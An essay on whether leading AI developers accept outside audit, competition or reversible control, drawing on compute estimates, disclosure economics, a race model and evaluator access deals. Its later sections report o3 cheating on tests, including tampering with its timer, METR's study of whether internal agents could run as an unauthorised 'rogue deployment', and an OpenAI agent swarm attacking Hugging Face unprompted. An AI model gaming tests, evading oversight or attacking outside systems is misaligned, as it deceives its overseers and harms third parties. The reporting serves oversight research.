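# Whether dominant AI developers accept independent audit, competition or reversible control over their systems

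## Which developers are dominant, and what could check them?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Five American firms have the most computing power for this training: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models; Meta, which makes Muse; and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI began as xAI, which Elon Musk has since merged into his rocket company SpaceX. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October that it would be renamed SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", though most sources still write SpaceXAI.

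A dominant developer is a frontier developer whose computing power, money or market position few others can match. Its decisions about what to train and release affect many people who had no part in them. Three things could check such a company: independent audit, in which outsiders inspect its systems and report what they find; competition, which lets customers turn to a rival; and reversible control, which gives someone the power to stop or undo its decisions. A company may accept any of these in full, refuse it, or agree on terms that barely limit its freedom, so the terms of an agreement matter at least as much as its announcement.

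### Compute, and who has it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Developers use it partly for research and training and partly for inference, which means running finished models for customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half and half. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. This explains much of the advantage of having more chips, because a company can try more ideas and discard more failures before it commits to a large run. It can also serve more paying customers.

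Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so it is only a rough measure of what a cluster can do. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and the chips' main owners, as its *AI Chip Owners* describes them.

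| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

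The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The gap between first and fifth is more certain, with the top median nearly three times the fifth. These figures are a year old, and the field changes quickly. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

The last column matters for the question of checks because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of those five, only Google and Meta run laboratories near the frontier. Some owners compete with the developers that rent from them. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a large data centre that SpaceXAI owns. Owners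 have some leverage over these developers because they could in principle withhold capacity, though no safety rule mentions this.

The number of AI chips a company owns overstates the computing power it devotes to frontier models. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world total, but they also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents some out. A parent company could move chips from advertising to its AI laboratory, giving the laboratory more computing power faster than a rival could build a new data center.

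The largest AI data centers now have power capacities comparable to those of power stations. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site that serves Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are outsiders' estimates, and about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true order of the top three could be the reverse.

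Figures for capital spending are firmer because they come from the companies' guidance to investors, although they still include planned spending for part of the year. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January's guidance. Most of the money is for chips and data centers. SpaceX plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. The 2027 figure is higher than any of the other four companies' plans for 2026 and deserves some caution until a first-hand source confirms it.

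Spending on this scale strains even very rich companies. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Companies that have the money for more compute must also wait for it. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, and the company spent less than analysts had predicted, partly because outside firms delivered capacity late.

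Much of the money goes to Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the data-centre revenue. Nvidia has also promised its own suppliers $390 billion in future purchases, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of multiyear deals for memory. These figures do not show Nvidia's share of the chip market, where Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei also have products. But while chips are scarce, a supplier of that size has some influence over which developers can grow.

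### Strong in chips, in models or in customers

A developer can be dominant in resources, model quality or market share. At present, no company clearly leads in all three.

Which developer has the best model depends on how quality is measured. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Since October, 60% of the index has come from tests with private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for a model to score well because it saw the test in training. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. The top model can change within weeks. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

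Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranks the companies differently. Its overall ranking for the last full week of November, in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), has Google in the first three places, Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth, and no OpenAI model in the top ten. A company can lead in voters' preferences and be ordinary at hard tasks, or the reverse.

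Market share is the hardest of the three to establish. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around a billion users. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, also claims a billion for Gemini. These counts don't measure market share, because the same person may use both services, and a student who asks one question a month counts as much as an engineer who works with the model all day. Shares of spending would be more useful, since they would show which company's customers had the most to lose by leaving.

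Chinese developers are somewhat behind on these measures. The best Chinese entry in the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 points to the leader's 58. On Arena, the top Chinese model ranked 22nd overall, with a rating of 1,488 to the leader's 1,527. By the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point gap gives the leader an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. That is a small margin for models 21 places apart. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth. American export controls restrict the chips that these companies can buy. Epoch AI's count of Chinese compute consists largely of Huawei's own chips and Nvidia and AMD chips made to comply with the controls, and it excludes smuggled chips.

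Several Chinese firms release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run them. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. The Chinese developers therefore matter here mainly as rivals that customers might turn to.

### Examiners, rivals and recalls

An independent audit is an examination of a developer's models or practices by people the developer does not employ or direct, ending in a stated finding. Bank examiners do this kind of work. They answer to a government supervisor, read loan files that depositors never see, and judge whether the bank is sound. The bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Much of what they write stays confidential, so an audit can be effective without publication if the finding goes to somebody with the power to act on it. In AI, the auditor is usually an evaluator,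 an organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's safety claims. Where no supervisor backs the evaluator, the audit depends more on publication to be effective.

Competition can check a supplier without an inspector, because dissatisfied customers can buy elsewhere. If a baker thinks a mill's flour has got worse, the mill loses the sale, provided there is another mill and the baker can switch without rebuilding the bakery. But customers punish only the faults they notice and mind. This limit matters a good deal for AI, because a model that helps its buyer while endangering a third party may sell very well.

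Reversible control means that someone can stop, withdraw or undo a developer's decision after it is made, including by replacing the people who made it. In a product recall, for example, a carmaker takes back cars with faulty brakes, either voluntarily or on a regulator's order. Withdrawing a closed model, which runs on servers the developer controls, is technically simple. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month, all of them closed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model in the same way, because copies stay on other people's machines. For closed models, the main question is whether the power to withdraw them belongs to the executives who released them or to a board, court or government that might disagree with those executives.

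The three checks depend on one another. Someone has to find a fault before a product can be recalled for it, and an audit may change nothing if its readers can neither withdraw the product nor buy elsewhere.

### What outsiders cannot see

All three face the same obstacle, which is that only the developer knows what its unreleased models do. Even computing capacity is hard for outsiders to measure. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For the other companies, Epoch AI relies on financial filings, analysts' estimates, studies of data centres and partial disclosures. The table gives a wide range for Google DeepMind, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders know little about how Google divides its chips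 between the laboratory and everything else. Researchers can at least infer the power of the machines in a data centre from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, but they can't observe an unreleased model this way.

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it, and the rankings above depend on that access. Before release, the developer's staff may already be using the model in their own work, a practice called internal deployment. Outsiders learn what the staff discover about its abilities and failures only if the company chooses to tell them or a rule requires it to.

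Release does not close the gap entirely, since the public version may differ from what the developer has. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers through a security product. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. In testing, according to PYMNTS, that model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. There are good reasons to keep such tools from the public, but the restriction means that people who test the ordinary version learn little about the restricted one, and that the company decides who may examine it.

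The gap weakens each check differently. An evaluator that can test only what the developer supplies may miss the system that matters most. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company, are supposed to reduce this problem. Customers compare finished products and cannot see what a developer runs internally. A board or regulator that can stop a system must first learn of the danger, often from an employee of the company that built it.

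### Degrees of acceptance

Companies rarely answer a proposed check with a plain yes or no. The scale below is a working tool for comparing their answers on audit and reversible control. It has no basis in law or in any professional standard.

| Level | The developer's position | An audit at this level | Reversible control at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses the check | No outsider may examine the model | Nobody outside management may stop a release |
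| 1 | Promises it | The company says that it will invite evaluators | The company says that it will pause if a danger appears |
| 2 | Accepts it, but keeps a veto over access or publication | Evaluators test what the company selects, or publish only with its approval | An outside panel may recommend a halt, but management decides what it sees |
| 3 | Accepts it without a veto over findings, but can end the arrangement | Evaluators publish their conclusions; the company may decline to renew | A panel can order a halt; management can later dissolve the panel |
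| 4 | Cannot end the check alone, because law or contract binds it | A statute requires the examination | A regulator or court can order withdrawal |

Whether an arrangement is at level 2 or level 3 depends on who controls the evaluator's conclusion. Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it have information removed from the evaluator's report before publication. If the right covers only trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon, the conclusion can still be published in full, and the arrangement may still count as level 3. If the developer can use the right to remove the conclusion, the arrangement belongs at level 2, whatever the contract calls it.

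A developer can withdraw from a check at level 3 but not at level 4. This difference may not matter for years while the company and its evaluators agree, but it becomes important when a finding threatens a valuable release. A higher level does not mean a better inspection, though. Outsiders may, for now, learn far more from a thorough review that a company invites and could cancel, which is level 3, than from a law that requires one summary a year with little detail, which is level 4. The same developer can also be at different levels for different checks or models.

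Competition needs a different test: whether rivals can enter the market and customers can leave. A company does not accept rivals by signing an agreement. On the figures above, a newcomer would need the equivalent of about 600,000 H100 chips just to match the smallest of the five developers as it stood in December 2025. Even Microsoft has to wait for chip deliveries, and the newcomer might have to rent chips from a company whose models it hoped to beat. To leave, customers need a comparable model elsewhere, and a business that has built its software, records and working habits around one supplier must also be able to move them at a cost it can afford.

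## Why would a developer accept a check, or refuse one?

An outside check burdens a company even when the inspector finds nothing wrong. Staff spend time answering questions, a release may slip, and outsiders gain the power to embarrass the company. A developer that accepts anyway either expects some benefit in return or cares about the result for its own sake. Economists identified most of the possible benefits decades ago while studying ordinary goods and government debt, but their arguments apply only partly to AI.

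### Proving quality to buyers who cannot see it

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows why a monopolist who may stay silent about quality but cannot lie does best to disclose it, even without a competitor. Suppose the monopolist sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each and knows how many are in each box. Lying is impossible because buyers can count the apples at home and enforce a guarantee. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, buyers assume that a box with no promise is empty, so a seller with any apples earns more by stating the true number.

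Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman omits, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Economists call this process unravelling. When there are several sellers, the best discloses first, the second best then discloses to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on. If the market for AI worked this way, there would be little need for a law requiring audits, because every developer except the worst would invite evaluators and buyers would assume the worst about any developer that refused.

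The result depends on strong assumptions, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) sets out in a review of the field. These include that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers value every improvement and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI.

Buyers have to know that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can check a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, but a developer's customers can't, because only the company knows which tests it ran before release. Customers also have limited patience. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only some of the data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. A developer that ran forty tests and had room for five in its launch announcement would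 publish the five best results, all of which could be accurate.

Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory games in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A business that chooses an AI supplier every year or two gets little such feedback.

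Sometimes every company in an industry prefers not to disclose a risk their products share. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, all of whom were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes did less harm than others, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. The developer with the safest model could have a similar reason not to disclose how often such models fail.

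The most serious problem with the disclosure argument is that it depends on buyers wanting the quality being audited. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, that much of the harm from AI is likely to fall on people who never bought it. Under the disclosure argument, developers therefore have a fairly strong motive to accept audits of what customers care about and a weak one to accept audits of the gravest dangers.

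Grossman suggests a warranty when nobody can verify quality directly. A buyer can't judge how well a factory built a car but can see when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a guarantee against breakdown in place of a statement about quality. A developer could likewise promise to pay for specified failures, such as a leak of customer records. This works for losses the company can afford, but no company can credibly promise to cover a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

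American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, which gave makers of good ones a way to stand out. The form of the finding also affects who volunteers. *Coarse Grades* argues that a certificate that reports only pass or fail can attract more firms than one that publishes exact scores, because a firm that barely passes looks as good as the rest. The public can learn more overall if the extra participation outweighs the lost detail. A developer might thus accept a certificate and refuse a full report even if it has nothing terrible to hide. Dranove and Jin add that a seller with good results this year may also be cautious because it fears having to publish worse ones later.

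### Gaining by giving up a freedom

Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that corporations have a right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because others would have little reason to believe its promises. Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this kind of reasoning to a state in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Seventeenth-century English kings had often broken their word to lenders. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown lost much of its control over taxation and the courts, and was soon able to borrow far more than before. North and Weingast argue that lenders trusted the government because the king could no longer easily cheat them.

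A developer's equivalent of these lenders might be a hospital deciding whether to hand over patient records, a government that wants to use a model for sensitive work, or a researcher deciding where to take a job. If they would otherwise stay away, the company gains by giving someone else the power to stop it. The strength of that commitment depends on whether management can take the power back. A promise to invite evaluators (level 1 on the scale above) commits the company to very little, while a check it cannot end alone (level 4) commits it to a great deal.

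OpenAI's 2018 pledge, which Askell and colleagues quote, is an example of the weaker kind. The company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. As worded, the pledge let OpenAI judge when a project had come that close and gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

The same logic can lead a developer to make room for rivals. A customer that fears high prices once it depends on one supplier may pay more, or sign sooner, if it can move its records and software elsewhere. But the developer gains from this only while customers hesitate. Demand for computing power currently exceeds supply, and a developer with more customers than it can serve has less reason to reassure the doubtful ones.

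### Courts, governments and smaller rivals

Lawsuits give a company reasons to accept an audit and reasons to avoid one. If a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, a record of outside tests and prompt repairs is useful evidence in its favour. But the record can be used against the company if an evaluator reported a fault and the company released the model without fixing it.

Sellers of other products may also be tempted to remain ignorant. Dranove and Jin describe work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which a duty to disclose may lead sellers to gather less information about quality when it is costly to gather. A drug company that had to publish every study of side effects might run fewer studies. A law that made developers publish every dangerous result, without also requiring them to test, could likewise lead them to test less.

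Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it has, so, as Askell and colleagues note, it may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose damages would exceed its means. An audit that reduced the chance of such a catastrophe from 2% to 1% would be worth a lot to the public but might save the company relatively little in expected damages.

A developer may also accept a mild check to avoid a harsher one. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it, with varying results. Askell and colleagues compare two American programmes: Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body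 that can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. If so, companies that offer self-regulation to keep the government away may be removing the oversight that makes self-regulation effective.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep newcomers out. An audit that costs about the same for every company would serve this purpose well. A $5 million audit would equal 0.01% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, but 10% of the funds of a start-up with $50 million.

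The effect of an audit rule on competition depends heavily on whether it requires disclosure or approval. Economists still disagree over whether licensing keeps competitors out, keeps quality up, or both. Dranove and Jin point out that disclosure, by contrast, has no direct effect on who may enter a market. A newcomer that only has to publish an audit is free to sell if it can afford the auditor. If it needs approval before release, the approving body, and anyone with influence over it, can shut the newcomer out. Stigler's argument is also much weaker where a rule covers only the largest developers, because they then bear the cost themselves.

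### Delay and trade secrets

A new model can lose the top place in the rankings within weeks, so a month-long review could take up most of the time it would be the best on sale. How much this matters depends on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues note that an early company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce staff and hardware. But later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages are often larger. A developer that objects to delay is therefore assuming that being first is valuable in its market, which may not be true.

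Trade secrets are a more solid reason to refuse a check. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain why developers want to keep some information from evaluators. A model's weights, or trained parameters, cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce. The details of its design and training are valuable too. By one estimate the paper cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a leak could save a rival a large part of its next computing bill. A description of a model's safeguards could help people get round them.

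Developers may also have less creditable reasons for withholding information. A developer may want to hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims, or to be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested, because the version that performs best in an audit may differ from the one that sells best. Bucknall and colleagues suggest addressing the second problem by giving each version an arbitrary identification number. The number would reveal nothing about how the model works, so a company could hardly cite trade secrecy as a reason to refuse.

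### How much a leader can afford

Fear of rivals gives a developer another reason to refuse a check, even one it thinks would be good for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

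When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on the enmity between teams, *e*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its chance of success, and so its expected gain, is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two gains are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, but beyond it the leader would lose the race. With a lead of 0.2 and the model's maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the lead is as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

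An audit is a precaution in this sense if it takes time or staff away from development. But audits also produce information, and in this model information about capability raises the chance of disaster, because teams that discover a rival is close behind cut their precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know everything. On this reasoning, an evaluator should publish its conclusions about safety and be more careful about publishing measurements of an unreleased model's capability.

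The percentages mean little outside the model, because it assumes one race, one prize and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Real AI development may be a race without a finishing line, as Askell and colleagues point out, and safer products can attract customers. The model's more durable lesson is that developers have more to lose by taking precautions when competition is close. Askell and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. When front-runners are close, they say, each has more to gain by breaking an understanding about safety and more reason to suspect that the other will.

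### Two firms and an audit: a constructed example

The following invented numbers show how a penalty can change a company's decision. Two equal firms, A and B, each decide whether to accept an audit. If both refuse, each gets 0. If both accept, each gets 3, because customers trust the industry more and accidents are rarer. If only one accepts, it loses 5 through delay and lost business, and the other gains 4. Any firm that refuses also incurs a penalty *p*, which might be a fine, lost contracts or the departure of good staff. Each cell gives firm A's result first.

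| | Firm B accepts | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A accepts** | 3, 3 | −5, 4 − *p* |
| **Firm A refuses** | 4 − *p*, −5 | −*p*, −*p* |

Without a penalty, each firm does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If B accepts, A gets 4 by refusing and 3 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −5 by accepting. Both therefore refuse and get nothing, although both would do better if both accepted.

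When B accepts, A does better by accepting too if the penalty is above 1, because its payoff from refusing, 4 − *p*, is then less than the 3 it gets from accepting. When B refuses, A still does better by refusing until the penalty exceeds 5. Between 1 and 5 there are two stable outcomes, one in which both accept and one in which both refuse. Above 5, each firm does better by accepting, regardless of what the other does.

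In the middle range, the result depends on trust. If A thinks that B will accept with probability *t*, accepting gives A 3*t* − 5(1 − *t*) on average, and refusing gives it 4*t* − *p*, where *p* is the penalty. Accepting is better when *t* is greater than (5 − *p*)/4. A must therefore be more than 75% confident that B will accept if the penalty is 2, but only more than 25% confident if it is 4. So modest penalties can work if the firms have good reason to trust each other, and an audit whose results both can see may help create that trust.

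Now suppose A is ahead. It loses only 2 instead of 5 when it accepts alone, because most of its customers would wait rather than switch to a worse model. Any penalty above 2 then makes accepting A's best choice, whatever B does. B would still lose 5 by accepting alone, but it can work out that A will accept, and once A accepts, B needs a penalty of only 1 to follow. A's lead therefore lowers the penalty that guarantees acceptance by both firms from 5 to 2.

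That part of the argument about leaders is hopeful, but the outcome also depends on where the penalty *p* comes from. Customers impose it by leaving, which requires a rival to switch to. Employees impose it by joining a rival, and governments by threatening to withhold contracts or impose fines, which is harder when they depend on the company. A lead weakens each of these threats. If a penalty of 3 falls to 1.5 as A pulls ahead, A no longer accepts regardless of what B does, and both outcomes are stable again. If it falls below 1, A does best by refusing whatever B does, even though accepting alone would reduce its payoff by only 2. The leader can more easily bear the check, but others have less power to make it accept, and a very large lead could leave them with almost none.

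The example holds fixed the gain from being the only firm to refuse, but that gain would probably shrink as a firm's lead grew, since a leader far ahead would win most of the customers anyway. If it fell from 4 to below 3, A would accept without any penalty, provided that B accepted too. The effect of a lead therefore depends on which falls faster, the leader's gain from refusing or other people's power to object, and theory alone cannot settle that.

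### Repeated dealings, beliefs and conscience

Real companies face this choice again with every model. If both firms accept until one refuses, and both refuse from then on, a firm that faces no penalty for refusing gets 3 in every round by accepting, or 4 once and nothing afterwards by refusing. Accepting is then the better choice if the firm values each round at more than a quarter of the one before. This assumes that the other firm notices a refusal at once. If a refusal goes unnoticed for two rounds, the threshold rises to a half. Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, even among patient companies. Very fast progress does too, because a firm that could gain a decisive advantage in a single round would have little reason to care about the next.

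The firms may also disagree about the danger, and one sceptic is enough to end an arrangement that two worried firms could have kept. Suppose B thinks accidents are unlikely and values acceptance by both at 1 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, B now prefers to refuse whatever A does. A, an equal firm that doesn't share B's optimism, still refuses because it would lose 5 by accepting alone and only 2 by refusing.

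A developer may also accept a check because its staff do not want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only for profit, but they call this a worst case and do not believe it. In the table, a sincere wish to accept has the same effect as a penalty for refusing. If a clear conscience is worth 2 to a firm, a penalty just above 3 works as well as a penalty just above 5 did without it. Nobody can therefore tell from a single acceptance whether the company acted out of conviction or fear of the penalty.

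### What each motive predicts

A company's conduct over time and the terms it insists on are better evidence of its motives. The table lists behaviour that would count for and against each motive.

| Motive | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| *For accepting* | | |
| Proving quality | Pays for tests of what customers value and advertises good results | Accepts audits of dangers that customers ignore |
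| Binding itself | Gives up the power to cancel the check | Keeps the right to cancel it at will |
| Lowering liability | Tests where lawsuits are likely and records its repairs | Invites written findings on faults it does not plan to fix |
| Forestalling stricter law | Offers more when a bill advances and less when it stalls | Keeps its promises after the threat has passed |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Lobbies for costly rules and against exemptions for small firms | Supports rules that bind only the largest developers |
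| Sincere concern | Accepts a finding that delays a valuable release, without outside pressure | Drops the check when it becomes expensive |
| *For refusing* | | |
| Avoiding delay | Welcomes reviews that run during training or after release | Refuses reviews that would delay nothing |
| Guarding trade secrets | Allows inspection on its own premises and lets the evaluator publish its conclusion | Removes a conclusion that contains no secret |
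| Avoiding evidence for courts | Prefers spoken briefings and involves its lawyers early | Publishes its faults in detail |
| Keeping up with rivals | Offers to accept if the others do, or asks for a law that binds all | Opposes a rule that binds every rival equally |

A developer that calls for a national audit law may want protection from less careful rivals, a mild law in place of a harsh one, an obstacle for start-ups, or safer AI. The details of the bill it supports help distinguish these motives. A developer that fears being undercut wants a rule that every serious competitor must obey, and has no need to burden start-ups that train small models. One that hopes to avoid strict rules will try to have the national law override tougher state laws. One that mainly wants safer AI should still support the bill after an amendment removes the developer's commercial advantage.

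## How much do developers let outside evaluators see and publish?

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, is a typical case. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says o3 was tested by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and by private organisations including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch.

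METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3. It caught the model cheating in 1–2% of test cases, once by tampering with the clock that timed it, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. A test like this can show that a model cheats, but not what in its training led it to cheat, whether the company's own monitoring would have detected the cheating, or how the model behaves when engineers use it in their daily work.

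OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety. On this description, outside evaluators mainly check claims that someone else has chosen.

### Four companies open their internal models

In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers companies and the AI agents working inside them. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

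Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so this arrangement gave METR more independence.

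Of the five dominant developers, only SpaceXAI is missing from the list of participants. METR may never have asked it to take part, or it may have declined. It may also have joined and then withdrawn, which METR let companies do silently until they had approved the use of their information.

Because companies can withdraw silently, readers can also take less comfort from the results of those that stayed. Suppose six companies join and two withdraw after reading alarming private reports. The public then sees an assessment of the four less worrying companies and cannot know that there were once six. Grossman's and Milgrom's arguments depend on people being suspicious when a company stays silent, but that suspicion cannot arise if nobody knows the company took part.

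Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. The report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. None of the four companies could block the joint report, so the report is at level 3 on the scale of acceptance. For its own part in the report, each company was closer to level 2, because it could withdraw and take its information with it.

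### Days and weeks on the premises

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They didn't have time to read all the material themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

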